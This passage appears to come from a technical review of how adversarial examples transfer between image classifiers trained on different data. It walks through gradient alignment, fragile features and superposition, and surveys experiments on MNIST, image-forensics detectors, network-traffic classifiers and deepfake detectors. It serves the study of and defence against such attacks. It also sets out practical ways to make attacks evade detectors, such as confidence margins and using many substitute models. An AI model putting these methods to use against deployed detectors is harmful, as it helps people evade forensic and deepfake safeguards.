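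The right-hand side is the white-box case, where all the signs match. For the logistic regression in the running example, this is the same calculation as the earlier formula with $p$.

Take an input with three pixels, at which the target's gradient is $(3, -1, 0.5)$:

| Target's gradient | Signs of the substitute's gradient | Sum | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0.5) | (+, −, +) | 3 + 1 + 0.5 | 4.5ε |
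| (3, −1, 0.5) | (+, +, −) | 3 − 1 − 0.5 | 1.5ε |
| (3, −1, 0.5) | (−, −, +) | −3 + 1 + 0.5 | −1.5ε |
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) | (+, −, +) | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.9ε |

The substitute with signs (+, +, −) matches the target's sign on only one of the three pixels, but it still raises the target's loss because that pixel affects the loss most. The substitute with signs (−, −, +) matches on the other two pixels and lowers the loss. An attacker with different data can therefore raise the target's loss without a substitute that resembles the target everywhere, if both models learn the same few strong signals from their data.

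In the last row, min-max training has shrunk the target's gradient to a fifth of its former size. Even a perfectly aligned substitute now raises the loss by only 0.9ε, less than the poorly aligned one did against the undefended target. The substitute's data influence the alignment, but min-max training can shrink the gradient available to any substitute.

Fixed-substitute retraining has no such general effect. Suppose a developer retrains only against examples with the signs (+, +, −), and the target's gradient changes from $(3, -1, 0.5)$ to $(3, -1, 2)$. Those examples no longer raise the loss, since $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$, so the retraining looks like a complete success. But an attacker whose substitute has the signs (+, −, +) now raises the loss by 6ε, up from 4.5ε before retraining. These invented numbers show why the choice of substitute, and therefore its training data, matters for this kind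 of retraining.

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the same steps give

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \lVert g_t \rVert_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues use this cosine as their measure of gradient alignment. They tested it on MNIST 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the substitutes. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box error rate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a related result for linear models, in which transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are.

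Demontis and colleagues also ask how much the substitute's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on another sample of data. At a given attack point $x$ with label $y$, they measure

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[L(\theta_s,x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[L(\theta_s,x,y)\big]^2$$

where the average is over different training sets $D_s$ and $\theta_s$ are the parameters learned from each. If this variance is large, the attacker may be climbing a peak that exists only because of the particular images in their sample. Simpler, more strongly regularised models had lower variance and were better substitutes on average. They remained effective when the researchers trained them on only a fifth of the substitute data.

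All of these training sets come from one distribution, so the experiments cover only the mildest kind of data mismatch. Data collected separately or drawn from a different domain could also shift the average loss around which the samples vary, and $V$ does not measure that shift. More data would reduce the variance but not the shift.

The substitute's simplicity may also explain DODEM's results on FD002. A CNN trained on one operating condition may have learned a smoother function than one trained on six, and smoother substitutes often transfer better. If so, the mismatched data helped the attack by making the substitute simpler. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Demontis and colleagues studied classifiers, whereas the engine models predict numbers.

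### Where the linear approximation fails

The approximation is good when the budget is small or when the target's loss has little curvature within the budget. It can fail badly for a decision tree, which has no useful gradient. In one of the random forests that Demontis and colleagues attacked, a tree distinguished 8 from 9 by whether a single pixel was above 0.002. An attack changed the tree's prediction by raising this pixel from 0 to 0.028.

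Training can also cause the failure. Tramèr and colleagues compared a standard Inception v3 network, a large image classifier, with one that other researchers had trained on one-step adversarial examples. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one, so the local gradient had become a worse guide to high-loss inputs. The average size of the gradient had also grown, from 0.10 to 0.17. Training had curved the loss surface close to each image, where the one-step attack measures the gradient, without removing the weak points further away.

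As a result, one-step examples computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, while examples from an undefended network with another architecture caused 36.3%. This can't happen under the linear approximation, where no transferred attack does more damage than the white-box attack. Data mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because the substitutes in this test had the same training data as the target. A developer who sees only the white-box figure might wrongly blame the higher transfer rate on the attacker's unusual substitute. The weakness came from the inner step of adversarial training, which searches for the examples to train on. The remedy is to search more thoroughly within the perturbation budget, using a method such as PGD, or to train on examples from other models, whose gradients the training cannot distort.

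The approximation describes changes in loss, which may not be enough to change the answer. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, look at the answer directly. An adversarial example transfers if the original and altered inputs lie on opposite sides of one of the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its answer changes. They argue that these boundaries depend on the training data, the learning algorithm and chance, because a network starts from random parameters and training on sparse data may never correct some of them.

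Researchers trained one substitute and 100 targets on MNIST with the same data and architecture, varying only the starting parameters. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and counted how many targets each example fooled. Examples made from the same image had similar transfer rates, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. So even under the shared-data assumption, transfer depended heavily on the starting image.

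Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks are of little use to an attacker who can't risk a single failure. That may be true of a spy at an airport, but a spammer can send thousands of messages and needs only some to get through. Katzir and Elovici's method also places the examples very close to the substitute's boundary, where a small difference between two models is enough to make the attack fail. Demontis and colleagues use the full perturbation budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer, which is known to help transfer. Katzir and Elovici's experiment therefore probably understates how dependable transfer is for a competent attacker.

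### Predictive but fragile features

Transfer attacks work when the two models' gradients align. Ilyas and colleagues argue that independently trained models have aligned gradients because of their data. Standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Two models trained on similar data will learn many of the same faint patterns, so an attack that reverses a shared pattern will affect both models.

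They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

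A fragile feature (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust") is clearly useful on unaltered inputs but stops being useful when an attacker can perturb them. For example, a pixel that is on average 0.1 brighter in 7s than in 3s helps a model tell the digits apart, but an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can easily reverse the difference. A difference of 0.9 would be much harder to reverse.

To test whether fragile features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They took an image of a dog, for example, perturbed it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did the same for the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the network got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images right,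 compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. When they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that visible dog features consistently pointed to the wrong label, it still got 43.7%. The network must have learned features from the perturbations that also help classify ordinary images.

They also trained five architectures on a set of this kind, made with one original network. The original network's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from the set. We would expect this if the perturbations contain features that both models use.

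The account implies that attacks should transfer better between models with different training data when the two datasets share more features. Separate samples from one collection share nearly all their features, so transfer should drop little. Separate collections for the same task share some features, but each may also have its own, such as traces of a particular camera or image format. Datasets with different domains or labels should share fewer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 review, likewise says that attacks across datasets must exploit weaknesses that do not vary with the data distribution. However, the transfer experiment of Ilyas and colleagues varied the architecture, so it supports this prediction only indirectly.

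We can use the same account to examine DODEM's proposal. Suppose one scanner leaves a faint grey edge on 7s, another leaves faint specks, and images from both have a slight blur at the corner of each 7. A target trained on the first scanner's images may use the edge and the blur, while an attacker's substitute trained on the second scanner's images uses the specks and the blur. The attack transfers only because both models use the blur. Retraining the target on examples from this substitute teaches it to rely less on the blur but doesn't change its reliance on the edge. Retraining on examples from a substitute trained on the first scanner's images can reduce its reliance on both.

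A developer could still have a reason to add a mismatched substitute. If the edge is a much stronger signal than the blur, it may dominate the same-data examples so much that the target learns little about the blur.

### Objections and later accounts

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features can't be the whole explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them. These perturbations don't transfer, and a network can't learn to classify real images from them. This supports the link between useful features and transfer, but it shows that a model can have weaknesses that don't come from fragile features. Gabriel Goh found that some visible features leak into the set with randomly chosen labels and account for a small part of its accuracy. The set labeled by a fixed rule avoids this problem, since its visible features point to the wrong answer.

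Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a way of training and carry little information about the content of the images. They repeated the test with three ways of training that don't use labels: comparing altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks trained only on robust or only on fragile features with networks trained on ordinary images. With the least favourable of the four training methods, counting training with labels, robust features gave 79% of the ordinary performance and fragile features 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways.

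This also weakens the premise behind DODEM. If two networks can learn from the same images and still share few weaknesses, then sharing training data does not guarantee that attacks will transfer between them. An attacker who has the target's data but guesses the wrong training method may do worse than one who has only similar data and trains in the usual way.

Adversarially training the substitute can also help the attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 adversarially trained image networks and found that examples made on them transferred significantly better than examples made on standard networks. This may be because adversarial training removes features peculiar to one model and leaves those that many models use, an explanation consistent with Ilyas and colleagues. An attacker may therefore be able to compensate for some of the missing data by choosing a better substitute.

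Two more recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Let $v_j$ be the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ how strongly the input activates it. When the network reads off concept $j$ from its internal state $h$, it gets

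$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from every other active concept. It is usually small because an ordinary image activates few concepts at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many so that their interference adds up.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlations in the training data influence how a network arranges its overlapping feature directions. Models trained on similar data therefore tend to have similar patterns of interference. In small synthetic networks with controlled arrangements, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements converged. The implication for mismatched data differs a little from that of Ilyas and colleagues. Two datasets could contain the same useful features and still produce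 models with different weaknesses if those features occur together in different combinations.

Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, and they present superposition as a sufficient cause of vulnerability that complements the other explanations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that it may be the main cause. In toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 internal units, they found that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real image network, so there they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition. If they are right, this would explain the loss of clean accuracy, because a network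 that overlaps its concepts less has room for fewer of them.

### A bound for future attackers

None of these accounts provides a guarantee for fixed-substitute retraining. The closest result is a theorem by Tramèr and colleagues in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the paper that proposed mixing in examples from several pretrained models. The theorem is based on domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on data from some sources performs on data from another, such as a model trained on daytime photographs and tested on nighttime ones. Here the training sources are attacks the developer has already seen, and the new source is a future attacker.

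Let $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$ be the distributions of adversarial examples made on the developer's $k$ pretrained models, and $\mathcal{A}^*$ the distribution of examples that the future attacker will send. The developer trains on $N$ examples, an equal number from each source. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out the clean examples and those made on the model in training. Write $\hat{R}(h)$ for the average loss of a model $h$ on the training examples, and $R^*(h)$ for its expected loss on the future attack. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

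$$\big|\hat{R}(h) - R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}} + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the models the developer could have obtained, such as every setting of one network's parameters. The Rademacher complexity, $R_N(\mathcal{H})$, measures how easily these models can fit random noise, and accounts for the gap between seen and unseen inputs. Both this term and the last one shrink towards zero as $N$ grows.

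The discrepancy term measures how different the future attack is from the attacks used in training:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big]\Big|$$

For each known attack, the discrepancy compares how often two models agree on that attack's examples with how often they agree on the future attacker's. It uses the pair of models for which these rates differ most, then averages that difference over the known attacks. With a single known attack, if some pair of models agrees on 90% of the known attack's examples but on 60% of the future attacker's, the discrepancy is at least 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues interpret a small discrepancy as meaning that models would rank in a similar order of robustness against the known and future attacks.

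Data mismatch affects the bound only through the discrepancy term. If the attacker trains a substitute on different data, $\mathcal{A}^*$ changes and the discrepancy may grow. The discrepancy does not shrink as $N$ grows, so generating more examples from the same pretrained models won't remove it. Adding a mismatched substitute to the training could lower the average discrepancy if its examples resemble the attacker's, or raise it if they don't. Knowing only that both substitutes were trained on different data from the target isn't enough to predict which will happen, because they may also differ from each other.

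The discrepancy can also grow when the attack becomes weaker. Suppose the attacker's data are so poor that the resulting perturbations work no better than random noise. Most models would agree on these nearly harmless images but disagree on the developer's adversarial examples, which makes the discrepancy large. The bound loosens even though the target is safer, so a large discrepancy doesn't by itself mean that existing retraining is inadequate.

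To compute the bound, a developer would need to know $\mathcal{A}^*$, the distribution of an attack that hasn't happened yet. Even with a good guess, they would still have to search over every pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$. Modern networks are also flexible enough to make the result nearly useless. Suppose some network in the class can reliably tell the future attacker's examples from the developer's. Then $\mathcal{H}$ may also contain one network that always predicts "3" and another that predicts "3" on the developer's examples and "7" on the attacker's. These two agree on almost all of the developer's examples and almost none of the attacker's, so the discrepancy is close to 1. If the loss is between 0 and 1, a bound near 1 gives almost no information about it. The complexity term can also be large for such networks at realistic values of $N$.

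*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound from the attacker's side that splits the attack's result on the target into its result on the substitutes and a transfer gap. The gap widens when the substitutes and the target come from different distributions of models, and an attacker without access to the target can't measure that difference either. A developer can learn more by training a substitute on other data and measuring the target's error on adversarial examples made with it, although the measurement applies only to substitutes like the one tested.

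## How much transfer is lost when the training data differ

Several researchers have measured transfer in this way on targets without adversarial training. To isolate the effect of the data, we need two attacks that differ only in whether the substitute shares the target's training data. Few of the papers make this comparison, but most report enough results for us to make it.

### Two halves of MNIST

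Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves and trained three small networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C each have two hidden layers of 100 units, while B has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would make one network misclassify it, then gave the altered image to the other two. They repeated the test after enlarging the changes from a typical size of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

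No two of these networks share both their data and their architecture. But A and C have the same architecture, so we can compare how each of them does when paired with B:

| Substitute and target | Same training images? | Error with smallest changes | Error with enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | yes | 26.2% | 98% |
| C attacks B | no | 8.2% | 50% |
| B attacks A | yes | 6.3% | 96% |
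| B attacks C | no | 5.1% | 22% |

These error rates cover all the attacked test images, including the roughly 2% that each network gets wrong without an attack. Random noise of the same sizes left the error below 3%.

With the enlarged changes, transfer fell by 48 points in one comparison and 74 in the other when the attacker didn't have the target's images. With the smallest changes, it fell by 18 points and about 1. The smallest changes move an image only just across the substitute's decision boundary, so few of them transferred even when the data were the same, and the transfer rate had little room to fall. The measured loss therefore depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the data.

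The account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts almost no drop in transfer between two halves of one collection, so a drop of 48 or 74 points is surprising. One possible reason is that the networks had fitted their halves very closely. None of the three made errors on its training images, and Demontis and colleagues later found that attacks transfer less well from substitutes whose loss varies a lot from sample to sample. Part of the gap could also be chance, because there was only one network of each kind.

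### Photographs from other cameras

Training the two models on separate collections of data for the same task is closer to a real attacker's situation. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on networks trained to detect either resizing of photographs or median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The training images came from either RAISE, a set of uncompressed photographs from three cameras, or VISION, a set of lightly compressed photographs from phones and tablets, with about 2,000 images taken from each.

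The main attack, BIM, stopped as soon as it fooled the substitute. At the stronger of two settings, with the same three-layer convolutional architecture for the substitute and the target, the attack on resizing detectors succeeded 69.2% of the time from RAISE to VISION but only 0.2% of the time from VISION to RAISE. For median filtering detectors, the rates were 84.5% and 94.2%, respectively. At the weaker setting, none of these transfers succeeded more than 7% of the time.

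Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks on forensic detectors generally don't transfer, but they often failed to transfer even when the substitute and target shared training data. When a three-layer substitute attacked a nine-layer target and both were trained on RAISE, the stronger attack on resizing succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so different data could hardly reduce it further. We can isolate the effect of the data by keeping that target and replacing the substitute with one trained on VISION. For median filtering, the success rate then fell from 82.5% to 79.6% for the stronger attack and from 18.1% to 0.8% for the weaker one.

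(The same detector has different clean accuracies in different tests, so the attacked images probably changed between them. If some came from the substitute's collection, the comparison also includes input shift.)

Two years later, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, showed how much of the failure came from the rule for stopping. Popular attack software tries to keep the change small, so it leaves images close to the substitute's boundary, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiment. Li and colleagues made the attack continue until the substitute was wrong by a set margin. If $z_i$ is the network's score for the correct class and $z_{1-i}$ its score for the other class, the attack stops when

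$$z_{1-i} - z_i > c$$

where $c$ is the confidence the attacker wants. With $c = 0$ this is the ordinary rule.

In one test, the substitute and target both had the three-layer architecture, but the substitute had learned to detect median filtering from RAISE and the target from VISION. At confidence $c = 0$, four attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 4.8% of the time. At the highest confidence tested, they succeeded between 95.0% and 97.4% of the time. This required larger changes to the image, but the typical pixel still changed by less than two of its 255 brightness steps. Because the data mismatch was the same throughout, testing only at $c = 0$ would have greatly overstated the protection it gives.

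Li and colleagues also attacked the nine-layer target trained on RAISE, using three-layer substitutes trained on each collection. They don't compare the two sets of results directly, but the comparison is fair because the changes to the images were almost equally large in both. The table gives the success rates at the highest confidence tested. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that reaches the required confidence.

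| Attack | Median filtering, substitute trained on RAISE | Median filtering, substitute trained on VISION | Resizing, substitute trained on RAISE | Resizing, substitute trained on VISION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.6% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD | 83.6% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 85.4% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 37.4% |
| MIM | 86.2% | 85.6% | 82.2% | 33.4% |

The attacker lost less than 6 points on median filtering and between 43 and 63 points on resizing, although both tests used the same two collections and the same architectures. So the loss from a data mismatch varies even when the mismatch is well specified. Barni and colleagues suggest that median filtering is easier to detect, so different networks learn similar features for it. They offer this to explain transfer between architectures, but it could also apply to transfer between cameras. Resizing may leave traces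 that depend more on how a camera has already processed the image.

### Unrelated tasks in network traffic

In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021), changing the dataset almost eliminated transfer. The three datasets contained traffic from household devices, some infected with malware; internet domain names, some real and some generated by malware; and measurements of network connections. The researchers trained convolutional networks with 9 or 15 layers, ran five attacks, and counted a transfer as successful if the average success rate on the target was above 50%.

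Success on the target was close to zero for all five attacks when the substitute and target had the same architecture but were trained on different datasets. Most attacks also failed when the two models had the same dataset but different architectures, though a few succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time.

The datasets also define different tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that an attacker needs the target's data. A substitute trained to separate infected from healthy devices is not trained to recognize malicious domain names. The result therefore applies to an attacker who has data for the wrong problem. An attacker who wanted to evade a detector of infected devices would more likely record traffic from other devices, and Nowroozi and colleagues did not test that.

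### Bing against Google

The DUMB experiments use separately collected data for the same task, on a larger scale. Alecci and colleagues trained 72 models on their Bing and Google photographs, one for each combination of three tasks, two sources, four class balances and three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11). They used each model as a substitute against all 24 models for its task, with seven attacks, for 12,096 tests in total. Another 864 tests used simple edits such as blurring the image or drawing a black square on it.

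The strength of each attack was tuned to fool the substitute as often as possible, with $\epsilon$ up to 0.3 for most attacks. The only restriction was that the altered images had to average at least 0.4 for structural similarity, where 1 means that two images are identical. These limits are loose enough that many of the changes would be easy to see.

Comparing C3 with C7 tests the effect of the dataset source better than comparing C1 with C5, because C1 is the white-box case. The paper shows the success rates for the eight cases only in charts, so it gives no exact figure for the loss in transfer. According to its text, all the attacks worked better when the architectures matched (C1, C2, C5 and C6) than when they didn't. Having the right architecture therefore helped an attacker more than having the right photographs.

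For men against women, the strongest attack, a version of FGSM designed to transfer, fooled the targets almost every time in four of the eight cases. These are presumably the four with matching architectures. If so, changing the source barely reduced transfer in those cases.

In the MNIST test, by contrast, sharing training images mattered more than sharing layer sizes. Part of the reason is that AlexNet, ResNet and VGG differ from one another far more than two small networks with different numbers of units do. Alecci and colleagues also fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones. Two models with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights, so they were already very similar before being fine-tuned on photographs from Bing or Google.

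One experiment tested the effect of the data source directly by comparing attacks from Bing-trained substitutes on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. In men-versus-women classification, attacks on Google-trained targets worked better, and those targets were less accurate on clean images. This shows that the direction matters, but both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison doesn't measure how much an attacker loses by not training on the target's source. The attacked images also appear to come from the substitute's own test set. If so, a Google-trained target was tested on Bing photographs whenever the sources differed, and the experiment mixed the effect of mismatched training data with that of a shift in the target's inputs.

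Transfer depended heavily on the task. Attacks transferred poorly between models that separate bicycles from motorbikes, which almost never make mistakes, and well between models that separate men from women, which make many more. Image forensics showed the opposite pattern, with more transfer on the easier task. Some of the difference could come from how Alecci and colleagues counted successes. They attacked images that "the model" had classified correctly, which probably means the substitute, since they gave each set of images to 24 targets. If so, a weak target's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

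Class balance mattered too. When only 20% of a target's training images had shown men, attacks that disguised men as women worked whatever balance the substitute had learned from. The opposite disguise was very difficult. In this test the target's own data seem to have mattered more than whether the substitute's data matched them. (DUMBer, a follow-up that adds adversarially trained targets, belongs to a later section.)

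### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separate these influences much more carefully. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated. The researchers trained 60 of them, one for every combination of three properties:

- **Backbone**, the main body of the network. There were three convolutional networks and three transformers, a newer type that processes an image as a set of patches.
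- **Pretraining**, the task a network learns before it learns to detect fakes. This was either classifying everyday objects, with a dataset called ImageNet, or recognising faces.
- **Manipulated training images**. These showed swapped faces, faces with someone else's expressions, entirely synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types together.

All 60 detectors learned from the same real images, so different training data here means different types of fake.

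Two attacks perturbed 2,000 manipulated images to make the detectors classify them as real, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The success rate includes only fakes that the target had detected before the attack. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard package that runs several attacks on each image. The other, CW-EOT, is based on the Carlini–Wagner attack. At each of its 100 steps, it averages over ten copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of every pixel. Both attacks fooled their own substitutes more than 99.7% of the time on average.

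Each detector attacked the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. Comparing the average for pairs that share training data with the average for pairs that don't would understate the effect of the data, because matching backbones are more common in the second group. A detector has the same backbone as one of the 11 others trained on the same data, but as two of the 12 trained on each of the other types of fake.

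Mamede and colleagues avoid this with matched comparisons. Take, for example, a ResNet34 substitute pretrained on objects and a transformer target pretrained on faces. There are four versions of each, one for each type of fake, and so 16 pairs. Four pairs share their training data and 12 don't. Subtracting the average success rate of the 12 from that of the four gives the effect of shared data for this combination, with the backbones and pretraining held fixed. The final estimate averages these differences:

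$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{132} \sum_{h=1}^{132} \Big( \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\text{same data}} - \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\text{different data}} \Big)$$

Here $h$ indexes the combinations of substitute and target designs. Six backbones and two kinds of pretraining give 12 designs for each, or 144 combinations. The comparison excludes the 12 combinations in which the two designs are identical, because with the same training data the substitute and target would be the same detector. This leaves 132. The comparison also excludes detectors trained on all four types, because their data overlap with every other detector's.

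The same method gives the effect of each other property. The figures are the percentage points that sharing it added to the attack's success:

| Property shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Type of architecture (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

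The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training data is 14.60 to 23.46 points under CW-EOT and 1.68 to 4.70 points under AutoAttack. Both effects remained significant after a correction for the study's 19 statistical tests.

Under CW-EOT, an attacker without the right type of fake lost roughly two thirds of their successes. The attack's success rates for pairs trained on the same single type of fake were 32%, 33%, 29% and 21%, an average of about 29%. Subtracting 19 points leaves about 10% for the matched pairs with different data. On average, sharing data helped the attacker under both attacks, contrary to DODEM's result on FD002.

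It is less clear why the effect was six times as large under one attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors respond similarly to very small local changes, while shared data lead them to learn the same cues. An attack that must survive rotation and noise may rely more on those cues. They did not measure gradient alignment or compare what the networks had learned, so this remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that CW-EOT aims for a margin beyond the substitute's boundary, which had a large effect in the forensics experiments. Running CW-EOT without the random transformations, and then without the margin, would help separate the two explanations.

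Partial overlap in the training data also seems to help, but not reliably. Under CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all four types and detectors trained on swapped faces, borrowed expressions or synthetic faces ranged from 24% to 34%. With detectors trained on edited faces, it was only 13% to 14%, although the combined set includes edited faces.

### Average and worst-case success

Success rates averaged over all substitutes were low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. From these averages alone, an operator might conclude that most attackers without inside knowledge would fail, so Mamede and colleagues also counted the images that at least one substitute could turn into a successful attack.

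The strict version of this test excludes every substitute that has the target's backbone or whose training set contains all of the target's manipulated images. For a target trained on one type of fake, this leaves five backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three other types of fake, or 30 substitutes. Using two attacks on each substitute gives 60 altered versions of every image, and an image counts as a success if any of the 60 fools the target. The average success rate was 64.48%, and CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%. When only the target itself was excluded, the rate was 96.37%.

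The average success rate can be low while the worst case is high, because different substitutes succeed on different images. If 30 substitutes each fool a target on 5% of images and their successes are independent, at least one succeeds on 79% of images. If they all succeed on the same images, that figure stays at 5%.

Mamede and colleagues call these tests oracles because they use the target's answers to pick the winning version of each image. An attacker who can send many versions of a fake to a detector and see the results could do something similar, although 60 attempts with nearly identical pictures might attract attention. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback has to choose a substitute in advance, so the average is a better guide to their chances. The 64.48% is an upper bound only for this collection of substitutes and attacks, and an attacker with more substitutes or a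 better attack could exceed it.

The strict test also doesn't remove all shared data. Every substitute learned from the same real images as the target. For the 12 targets trained on all four types of fake, the substitutes can be trained on any one of the four, so their manipulated images overlap with the target's too. Mamede and colleagues argue that this overlap is realistic because a company may combine public and private data, and an attacker can obtain the public part. We also can't attribute the fall from 96.37% to 64.48% to the data, because the exclusions also remove the matching backbones and reduce the number of substitutes from 59 to 30 or 40.

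The worst case can matter more than the average to a developer deciding whether to change their retraining, because it shows that attackers can use substitutes trained on other types of fake to find weaknesses in many of the images. But none of these targets had adversarial training, so the result doesn't show whether retraining on same-data examples would have removed those weaknesses.

### Difficulty, preprocessing and pretraining

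A difference between datasets can affect transfer in ways that have nothing to do with whether the two models' data match. One dataset may produce better substitutes, or targets that are easier to fool. In the resizing test, the mismatch between RAISE and VISION was the same in both directions, yet success was 69.2% one way and 0.2% the other. To remove such differences, researchers need independently trained substitutes and targets on both datasets. If $S_{RV}$ is the success rate of a RAISE substitute against a VISION target, and so on, the loss from the mismatch is

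$$\tfrac{1}{2}(S_{RR} + S_{VV}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{RV} + S_{VR})$$

Each dataset now appears as substitute and as target equally often on both sides of the subtraction, so a general advantage for either dataset cancels out. Barni and colleagues did not train the extra copies that $S_{RR}$ and $S_{VV}$ require. The deepfake comparison is already balanced this way, because every type of fake appears equally often as the substitute's data and as the target's in both groups. It does not measure chance differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each detector only once.

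The effect of preprocessing is harder to remove, because RAISE and VISION differ in compression as well as cameras, and a detector of faint pixel patterns could be sensitive to either. The deepfake comparison avoids this problem by using one benchmark and preparing every image in nearly the same way. This also makes it less like a real attack, in which the attacker would have different real faces, cameras and software. Those differences could make the loss larger than 19 points. But an attacker would probably try to collect the same types of fake that the target detects, which could make the loss smaller.

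Finally, the training data include the images used for pretraining. An attacker who has none of the images used to fine-tune a detector may still download the same public network that its developer started from. Under CW-EOT, success averaged 27% to 33% when the pretraining matched and 6% to 12% when it didn't. In the matched comparison, the effect of shared pretraining was 21.25 points, slightly larger than that of the manipulated images. The two kinds of pretraining also taught different tasks, so the data don't account for all of this effect. Still, an attacker described as having no access to the target's data may have a substitute trained on most of the same images.

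## Attacks made without the target's data, in the laboratory and on deployed services

The experiments in the last section used a standard attack and varied the substitute's training data. An attacker who knows that their data are poor would try to compensate by learning about the target directly or by choosing a substitute that depends less on its training data. If this is easy, developers can't rely on keeping their data secret for protection. How easy it is depends largely on whether the attacker can send inputs to the target and see its outputs.

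### Labels from the target

Papernot and colleagues tested how much the attacker's starting images matter in their query attack. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, a commercial service that trained a digit classifier automatically and hid its architecture and weights. They then attacked the classifier from two small starting sets. One held 150 images from the MNIST test set, which is part of the same collection but was not used to train the target. The other held 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. From each set, they trained a substitute on the target's labels over six rounds, then used it to alter 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

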